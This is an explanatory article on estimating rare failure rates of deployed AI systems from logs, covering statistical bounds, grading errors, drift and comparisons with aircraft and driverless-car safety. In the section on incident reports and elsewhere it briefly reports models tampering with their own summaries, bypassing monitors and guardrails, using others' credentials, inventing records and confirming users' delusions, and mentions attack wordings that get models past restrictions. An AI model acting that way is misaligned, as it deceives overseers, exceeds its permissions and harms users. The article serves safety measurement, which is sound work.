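# Estimating rare failure rates of deployed AI systems from logs when conditions change

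## What is a rare failure rate, and what does a deployment log record about it?

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents usually keep a deployment log, a timestamped record of the system's real uses with whatever the developer stores about each one. Estimating a rare failure rate means using this log to work out how often the system does something harmful or forbidden, when that happens perhaps a few times in a million uses. Typically, a system has run for some months, its log contains a handful of harmful failures, and someone (a safety team, a regulator, a board deciding on a wider release) has to say how bad the rate could be. Dividing the failures by the uses gives a first estimate but not an upper limit. That estimate may also be a poor guide to the next few months, because the model, its users and the people attacking it can all change.

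### Failures and denominators

A failure here is a logged use in which the system did something that meets a set definition of harmful or forbidden behavior. A grader, which can be a model, a classifier or a person, applies that definition to each use, and its mistakes carry over into the estimate. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, given here per million conversations.

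A failure rate depends on what counts as one use. For a chatbot, the unit can be a message, a conversation or a user. For an agent, which carries out a job in many steps using tools, it can be a single step or the whole task. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. The share of users is seven times as large because one such message is enough to count a user, however many ordinary messages that user also sends. A share of users also needs a stated period, because more people would have at least one such message over a month than over a week. For suicidal thoughts, the shares were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but these are harder to compare because the user figure included only explicit signs of planning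 or intent, while the message figure also included implicit signs and ideation.

These figures measure what people brought to ChatGPT, not how often it answered them badly, which would be a failure rate. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic, but it didn't give the rate before or after. It did publish an absolute score from a test of more than 1,000 hard cases, where the new model complied with the guidelines 92% of the time. But OpenAI had picked those cases because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warned that error rates on them don't represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% can't be used as a failure rate in deployment.

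OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported shares of users. It expected its estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit. They had language models grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, and found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of them. In these conversations the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs, for instance, or presented invented information. The rate also depended heavily on which conversations were counted. Moderate or severe potential for any of the study's three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on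 software development, which made up some 40% of traffic. If the share of software conversations grew, the overall rate would therefore fall even if conversations about relationships became no safer. The researchers also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That suits a study of disempowered users, but a failure rate calculated this way would leave out most of what attackers manage to extract.

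With agents, the gap between units can be far wider. In its account of the model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one model output. An agent may need many completions for one task. If it needed 200, and no task contained more than one unwanted action, a rate just under 0.01% of completions would mean unwanted actions in almost 2% of tasks. The share of tasks would be much smaller if many of the actions occurred in the same tasks, and the published figure is compatible with both cases.

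| Source | What was counted | Unit | Published share | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% | 700 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | 100 |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% | 760 |
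| Anthropic | Certain unwanted actions by the model | Monitored completions | under 0.01% | under 100 |

### The example log

The examples from here on use one invented log. A chatbot ran for 100 days and handled 100,000 conversations a day, 10 million in all. The grader, which we assume for now makes no mistakes, found 30 failures. Twenty happened on a single day, when one attack method, such as a wording that gets the model past its restrictions, spread among users. The other ten happened on ten other days, one per day, each through a different method. The remaining 89 days had no failures.

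The failure rate in this log is 30 divided by 10 million, or 3 per million conversations, far below anything in the table. This is an average over very different days. The rate was 200 per million on the day of the attack and almost exactly 1 per million over the other 99 days.

The figure also depends on the unit. If the average conversation contains five answers and each failure is one bad answer, the rate is 0.6 per million answers. If the 30 failures happened to 30 different users out of 2 million, the rate is 15 per million users over the 100 days. Counting successful attack methods instead of failed conversations gives a total of eleven, which is more useful for some purposes.

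### The logged rate, the long-run rate and the next period's count

The rate in the log is three per million, which, grading errors aside, is a fact about those 100 days. People who ask how bad the rate could be usually mean the long-run rate, which is the share of conversations that would fail if the same system ran indefinitely with the same kinds of users and under the same kinds of attack. Nobody observes that rate, because the log is only a sample. Another 100 days under identical conditions might have brought 24 failures or 37.

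The difference is clearest when the log contains no failures. The experiments in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) typically produced none in 2,000 responses per model, which supports an upper limit on the rate but doesn't make the rate zero. Even a much larger sample can miss a rare failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used samples of about 100,000 conversations. They calculated that a failure with a true rate of 30 per million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. That rate is ten times the rate in the example log, yet one sample in twenty would still contain no failures.

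Even when the long-run failure rate is known, chance affects the number of failures in the next 100 days, so a bound on the rate does not bound the count. Suppose the long-run rate is 3 per million, traffic stays at 100,000 conversations a day, and conversations fail independently of one another. The next 100 days will then bring 30 failures on average, but there is about a 45% chance of more than 30 and about a 95% chance of 39 or fewer. The observed rate varies much more over short periods. A single day has 0.3 failures on average, but about a quarter of days will have at least one, which is a rate of at least 10 per million for that day. A developer can therefore be right that the long-run rate is below 4 per million and still see 10 per million tomorrow.

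Failures in the example log are more clustered than this calculation assumes. If they were independent, about 26 of the 100 days should have had at least one failure, but only 11 did, and 20 failures on one day would be almost impossible. The figure of 39 is therefore too low for a system like this one, and how much too low depends on how often attacks spread.

When events are common, an estimate depends less on chance and more on the assumption that conditions stay the same. Sharma and colleagues multiplied their rate of 0.076% by an assumed 100 million conversations a day to estimate that about 76,000 a day have severe reality distortion potential. If those conversations were independent, chance alone would move the count by less than 1%. A larger error could come from applying a rate from one week of Claude's users to another chatbot or another month.

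### Two kinds of bound, and coverage

An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the log by a rule that puts it above the true long-run rate in a stated share of repeated logs, usually 95%. The 95% describes the rule, so if 1,000 developers each applied such a rule to their own log, about 950 would get a bound above their system's true rate. The other 50 would get a bound that is too low and couldn't tell this from their logs.

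A prediction bound is a number that the failure count in a future period should stay below with a stated probability. It is higher than the estimated rate multiplied by the expected traffic, because the developer doesn't know the long-run rate and the future count will vary around whatever that rate implies. For short periods, it can be several times higher.

Coverage is how often a bound lies above the value it is meant to bound. A rule that claims 95% coverage can have an actual coverage of 80%, or 50%, when its assumptions fail. In the example log, the obvious danger is treating the twenty failures from one attack as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

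Coverage is easier to check for prediction bounds than for confidence bounds, because a developer eventually observes the future count but never observes the long-run rate. A developer who issues a prediction bound every month can check after two years how many of the 24 held. To check a confidence bound, the developer has to prove that the rule producing it has the stated coverage, or test the rule on simulated logs with a chosen true rate.

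Published intervals usually cover only part of the uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. They computed the interval with the Wilson score method, a standard formula for independent observations. It is narrow because the sample contained 1.5 million conversations. It accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for classifier errors or differences between that December week and the next. The researchers thought the figure was probably too low, since people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

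### Why incident reports are not rates

Much of what the public knows about AI failures comes from incident reports, but counting these reports may not show how often failures occur. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for disclosing misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend), together with six cases. OpenAI said the cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, they also did not include every known case or represent the full range of severity.

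OpenAI is right about this, for two reasons. First, a report has no denominator, and six cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks but much less so in a billion. Second, people choose which cases to report. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag an incident, and technical staff decide whether it goes further. OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", so a rise in published cases after September 2026 could come entirely from better reporting.

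Two of the six cases show the difference between a count and a rate. In both, models tampered with the summaries they write for themselves to continue a long job. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries for an unreleased model, but we can't compare that model with others from this count alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during training, about eight times the 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported. Both rates come from training, and the rate among real users could be quite different.

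A large count of incidents doesn't establish a failure rate any more than a small one does. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, behaviour that the companies partly provoke for safety testing. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing the number of runs and how hard the testers were trying to provoke the behaviour. Collecting cases from many companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on what companies chose to publish, and its compilers concede that they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or never detected.

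An incident report establishes that a failure is possible, and often how it happened. For the example log, a good report on the day with twenty failures would explain why two thirds of the failures fell on 1% of the days.

### Drift, and what the log leaves out

A bound from past data applies to the future only if the system is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same in every period. Drift is any change that alters the measured rate, such as developers updating the model, users bringing new tasks, or attackers finding new methods. The grader can also drift, since a revised definition or a better classifier changes the measured rate even when the system behaves as before.

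A log also contains only some conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which predicts a new model's failure rate by having it answer an older model's logged conversations. OpenAI analysed only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and people planning an attack may well be less willing to share theirs. OpenAI also removed account-linked identifiers before the analysis. This protects users, but it prevents an analyst from telling whether ten failures came from ten people or from one person trying ten times.

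In a post on its approaches to measuring alignment, OpenAI listed further limits of measurement in production. The results depend on the work the models receive and on what the monitors can detect, and monitors may miss misbehaviour. Changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Data from inside the company reflects how OpenAI's own researchers work and may not represent other settings well.

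OpenAI also notes that a filter that blocks harmful answers hides how the model would behave without it. Suppose such a filter had stopped nine out of ten harmful answers in the example before they reached anyone. The model would then have produced about 300, and the 30 in the log would reflect the model and filter together. The rate of 3 per million would still be right for users of that product, but it would be ten times too low for a business customer who runs the same model without the filter, or for everyone once an attacker learns to get around it.

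OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures that are too rare to show up in routine traffic or too harmful to wait for. These agents change the model's task and environment, observe its response, and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records, for example. Dividing the number of failures they find by the number of attempts would not give the failure rate in deployment, because the agents chose conditions to make the model fail.

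## What does a log prove if every conversation is independent?

A developer has to assume something about how failures arise to turn a failure count into an upper bound. The simplest assumption is that every conversation fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in earlier conversations. The example log doesn't fit this model, but many published bounds use it. The model is also close to a best case, because clustered failures usually weaken the bound that a log of the same size can support.

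### A log with no failures

Suppose that none of the chatbot's 10 million conversations had failed. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1 per million, only about one such log in 22,000 would be free of failures. At 0.1 per million, 37% of them would be. A clean log is therefore very strong evidence against the higher rate and hardly any against the lower one. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean log has a probability of exactly 5%:

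(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 10 million conversations, the bound is about 0.3 failures per million. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of logs this size would contain at least one failure.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it for medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A hundred operations without a particular complication are still compatible with a risk of 3%. They recommended the rule for samples above 30. For 30 operations it gives a bound of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. At other confidence levels only the constant changes, so the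 bound is 4.6/n for 99% and 0.7/n for 50%.

The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper 95% bounds to be conservative may go wrong when they use those bounds in further predictions or decisions. Suppose the developer tracks twenty types of failure and the log contains none of them. Each type has a bound of 0.3 per million, and adding these up gives 6 per million. But no conversation failed in any of the twenty ways, so the rule of three also applies to the total and gives it a bound of 0.3 per million.

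### A log with thirty failures

Clopper and Pearson's exact method, from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any count. For k failures in n conversations, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. The binomial distribution gives that probability. When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same answer and is easier to use, because it depends only on the expected number of failures, m = np:

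e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−m) = 0.05, which is the rule of three again. For k = 30 the solution is m = 40.7. If logs of this size averaged 40.7 failures, only one in twenty would contain 30 or fewer. Dividing 40.7 by 10 million conversations gives an upper bound of 4.1 failures per million, compared with an estimate of 3 per million.

| Failures in 10 million conversations | Estimated rate per million | 95% upper bound per million | Bound divided by estimate |
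|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 4.07 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.2 |

The first failure raises the bound by only about half, from 0.30 to 0.47 per million. With more failures, the bound gets closer to the estimate in relative terms, so a developer whose system fails more often can estimate its failure rate with less relative error.

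The exact method is conservative because failure counts are whole numbers and no rule can achieve exactly 95% coverage at every possible rate. If the true rate were 0.2 per million, for instance, the bound would hold in every log, since even a log with no failures gives a bound of 0.3 per million. Readers also have to check whether a published figure is a one-sided bound, like the ones here, or the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, which raises that end to 4.3 per million for thirty failures.

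### How many failures to expect next

If a developer knew that the long-run rate was exactly 3 per million, the prediction bound for the next 100 days would be 39 failures, as calculated earlier. A normal approximation gives the same figure. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, here 30, so its standard deviation is about 5.5. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the bound is 30 + 1.645 × 5.5, or about 39.

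Chance affected the log's count as much as it will affect the next one, so a developer who has only the log has to add the two variances. The sum is 60, which raises the standard deviation to 7.7 and the bound to 30 + 1.645 × 7.7, or about 43 failures.

After 30 failures in the first period, an exact calculation gives a 95% prediction bound of 45 for the second. If both periods have the same traffic and the same failure rate, each failure is equally likely to fall in either one, like a coin toss. With 76 failures in total, the chance that 46 or more fall in the second period is below 5%. With 75 in total, the chance that 45 or more do is just above 5%. By the same reasoning, after 100 days without a failure, the bound for the next 100 days is 4, because five failures would all fall in the second period only 3% of the time.

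The prediction bound also depends on the length of the period. For the coming week, the example log gives a bound of 5 failures, or about 7 per million conversations. For the coming year, the bound is about 147 failures, or 4 per million. Most of the uncertainty over a week comes from chance variation, which largely averages out over a year, leaving mostly uncertainty about the long-run rate.

### When a clean result is evidence of safety

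Every clean test gives some upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound may be too high to be useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out when a clean result should change anyone's mind. The method takes two hypotheses, such as failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and computes the probability of the result under each. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the result should multiply the odds between the hypotheses.

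AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure 59% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, it would do so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so after a perfect score, someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. A perfect score is much stronger evidence when failures are more common. Between rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14.

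Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds when the number of trials is fixed. Suppose testing is limited to 100,000 trials, and a clean result counts as informative only if it at least halves the odds of the worse rate. Clean results are then uninformative for any rate below about 14 per million, and the example chatbot's rate of 3 per million is well below that. A log of 10 million conversations lowers the boundary to 0.14 per million, only because it has 100 times as many trials.

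A log also has the advantage over a benchmark of containing conversations from real use. As Kaur points out, a clean benchmark places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless someone can justify an assumption linking the two.

The boundary depends on how much evidence people demand, which Kaur derives from how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 92,000 clean trials. With 10 million trials, the regulator could apply this standard to rates down to about 0.9 per million.

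The same arithmetic shows how much one failure should count. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure in 520 trials multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 1.54, while 520 trials without a failure multiply them by 0.77. On a logarithmic scale, the failure is 1.7 times as much evidence. As failures become rarer, with the worse rate still twice the other, this gap widens until one failure nearly doubles the odds and a log without failures barely changes them. The two results are equally strong evidence when the worse rate is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 trials, or about 7 per million for 100,000 trials.

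Kaur finds that above the crossing point the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1 in 100. This is correct, but at that rate a single failure is also evidence for the better hypothesis, because the worse one predicts about five failures in 520 trials and the better one between two and three. A clean sheet outweighs a failure that counts against the system only at rates between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can fail in that way, which no number of clean conversations can rule out.

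Testing that adapts to the model can provide far more evidence per attempt. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, with testers adjusting their attacks to the model's answers. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also have succeeded against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns together would lower the odds by less than that. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. This method requires measuring both success rates, and laboratories almost never report even the rate for unsafe models.

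### Aircraft software and driverless cars

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how confident an observer with no prior opinion should be in a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of failing within the next t₀ hours. One requirement the paper considers, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

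An observer with strong prior beliefs can become confident sooner, but mostly because of those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe almost from the start that the software is that reliable. They also considered a good record with earlier products, several independently written versions of a program, and mathematical proofs, and concluded that even a combination of these would fall well short of justifying confidence in a billion hours. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

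*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take around 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take about 400 years. The chatbot in the example would reach 96 failures in about 320 days.

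In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but a larger fleet only shortens the time needed to drive the same number of miles. Strigini, whom Jones was answering, accepted that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, which is normally false. He still thought it useful, because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions must be far too optimistic.

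Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. At the old national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.10, just above the human rate. With one death, the distance needed to bring the upper bound down to the human rate would rise to about 435 million miles. But Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so its total doesn't establish 271.3 million miles without a death. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and motorcycles and counts people killed, while Waymo counts its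 vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets.

The data are much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death 95% below the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The one-sided Poisson upper bound for a count of 3 is 7.8, which is still about 87% below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and with so few crashes, two more confirmed ones would lower the 87% to 82%.

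The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

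*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter selection of crashes, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the study's totals as 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the driverless cars used no freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes on the streets where they drive, but it doesn't settle how they compare on deaths or how they would do on other roads.

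### What the bounds assume

The bounds for the example log all assume that the labels are correct. If the grader had missed half of all failures, the log would contain 60 failures, and the upper bound would be 7.4 per million instead of 4.1. The error could not be detected from the count of 30 alone. Labelling even car crashes takes judgement. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report.

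The bounds also rely on the assumption that conversations are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption when estimating how often a model fails on repeated runs of one prompt. Broadwater treats it as an approximation because server conditions, for example, can affect many answers at once, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. In the example log, the burst of twenty failures on one day is a more obvious reason to doubt the figure of 4.1 per million.

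The last assumption is that the average failure rate stays constant. Conversations can differ greatly in risk as long as the mix stays the same. If 1% of conversations failed at a rate of 300 per million and the others never did, the average would be 3 per million and the bound would still hold. The bound would no longer be valid if the mix or the system changed.

Waymo combines all its software releases in one total because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. A chatbot developer faces the same choice after every update, including updates meant to fix a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program less reliable, and that developers can seemingly gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time without seeing a failure from it. If the developer had updated the example chatbot after day 60, the log would contain only 4 million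 conversations with the current version. Even if none of those had failed, the bound for that version would be 0.75 per million, two and a half times the bound from 10 million conversations without a failure.

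## How do grading errors change the estimate?

The bound of 4.1 failures per million for the example log assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders miss some failures and flag some harmless conversations. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly every conversation is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

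Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000. It would flag 24 of the 30 failures in the example log, along with about 1,000 of the other 9,999,970 conversations. Dividing these 1,024 flags by 10 million conversations gives a rate of 102 per million, which is 34 times too high. Only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would be failures. Catching every failure would add six flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 500.

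The graders at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month, had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were right. The team then ran most graders several times on each answer and counted a failure only if every run found one. They also picked the best model for each grader and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, serious failures would count. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags (49%) were right.

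Stricter graders can miss more failures. If each run independently catches 80% of failures, a grader that requires three runs to agree will catch only 51%. If the runs always make the same mistakes, repeating them changes nothing. Rohlfs and colleagues tested for missed failures using 570 invented severe cases, between 12 and 79 per grader, and the graders flagged them all. But flagging 12 out of 12 cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%. The team also kept only unambiguous cases, so the test doesn't measure how many subtler failures the stricter graders miss.

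### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let p be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and q the share of conversations that the grader flags. Every flag is either a failure that the grader caught or a harmless conversation that it flagged by mistake, so

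q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives q = f + (s − f) × p, and solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 102.4 per million and f is 100 per million. Dividing their difference, 2.4 per million, by 0.7999 recovers the true rate of 3 per million.

The correction works here only because we know f exactly and the number of flags happens to equal its average. Across repeated logs, the number of flags would have a standard deviation of about 32, more than the 24 correct flags. About 22% of logs would have fewer than 1,000 flags, which would make the estimated failure rate negative.

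A developer also has to estimate f, which adds much more error. Suppose people label 100,000 harmless conversations, of which the grader wrongly flags 10 on average. If it happens to flag 8, the estimated failure rate is 28 per million. If it flags 12, the estimate is minus 22 per million. The estimate is negative whenever the grader flags 11 or more, which would happen in about 42% of such samples. People would have to label 100 million harmless conversations, ten times as many as the log contains, to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate of f to 1 per million.

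Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance that shows where the trouble comes from:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + s(1 − s)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of graded conversations, m the number of known failures used to estimate the sensitivity, and r the number of known harmless conversations used to estimate the false-positive rate. When failures are rare, p² makes the second term tiny, but the third term stays almost full size because (1 − p)² is close to 1. Grading more logged conversations increases n, which shrinks only the first term.

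In their own example, which involves a much more common condition, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In the study used to check the test, 1 of 32 people without HIV had tested positive. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. One more false positive among those 32 people would have made the estimate negative.

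Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes a log full of unreliable flags look like one with no failures. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that traditional confidence intervals around the corrected estimate contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence level. Intervals from a Bayesian method and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel contained it about as often as they should. But the simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so they provide little evidence about rates of a few per million.

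Testing against a limit has the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) translates a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate by the same arithmetic. To show that the example chatbot fails less than 5 times per million, the developer has to show that its flagged rate is below 104 per million, or 1,040 flags in the log. Showing this with 95% confidence would require fewer than about 987 flags, but false positives alone produce 1,000 on average. The chatbot meets the limit comfortably but would pass the test only about one time in eight, even if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly.

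### Combining machine labels with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines many cheap machine labels with a small number of trusted ones, usually from people. Its estimate of a failure rate is

λ × (share of the log flagged) + average of (trusted label − λ × grader's label)

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average is taken over a random sample that has both human and grader labels. If λ is 1, the formula subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from the raw flagged rate. If λ is 0, it ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the grader is, because the second part of the formula subtracts, on average, whatever the grader adds in the first.

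*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictions must be independent of the data used for inference, which is easy to break. A developer who has adjusted the grader's instructions until it agrees with a set of trusted labels needs a new set of labels for the correction.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 100,000 trusted labels and λ = 1, the estimate for the example log has a standard deviation of 32 per million. If we use only the trusted labels, the standard deviation is 5.5 per million. The best λ is about 0.023, the same as the share of flags that are right, so each flag counts as about a fortieth of a failure. Using this λ lowers the standard deviation only to 5.4 per million. A grader with a false-positive rate of 1 per million would be much more useful, because about 71% of its flags would be right. The best λ for that grader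 would lower the standard deviation to 3.6 per million.

In practice the developer also has to estimate the best λ. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the version of the method that estimates λ beats trusted labels alone only if the grader's labels correlate strongly enough with the truth, where the correlation needed depends on the number of trusted labels. In the example the correlation is 0.14, and a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains 0.3 failures on average. Most such samples contain no failures, so the developer can't estimate the correlation from them.

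Recent papers on model graders recommend different corrections, mainly because they assume different things stay constant. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimate with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the log and the trusted labels. This estimate stays unbiased when the true rate differs between the log and the trusted labels, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. In their simulations, intervals that ignored grading errors almost never contained the true score, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. However, apart from zero, the lowest rate they simulated for either outcome was 5%.

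*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a grader's error rates differ between two models, using one set of rates for both can produce a confident estimate that the worse model is better. Fiedler measures a grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. A perfect grader scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's score separately for every model it grades.

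The example grader would score 0.80 on this scale, better than any score in Fiedler's math and biology tests, but would be almost useless for estimating the failure rate. For rare failures, a report should give the false-positive rate and the number of trusted labels behind it. If an update to the chatbot raised the false-positive rate from 100 to 110 per million, correcting with the old value would overstate the failure rate by 12.5 per million, an error about four times the true rate.

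A developer who can label a random sample of the current log doesn't need to assume that error rates carry over. I expect this to settle which method to use for most deployment logs, but the developer still has to decide which conversations people should read.

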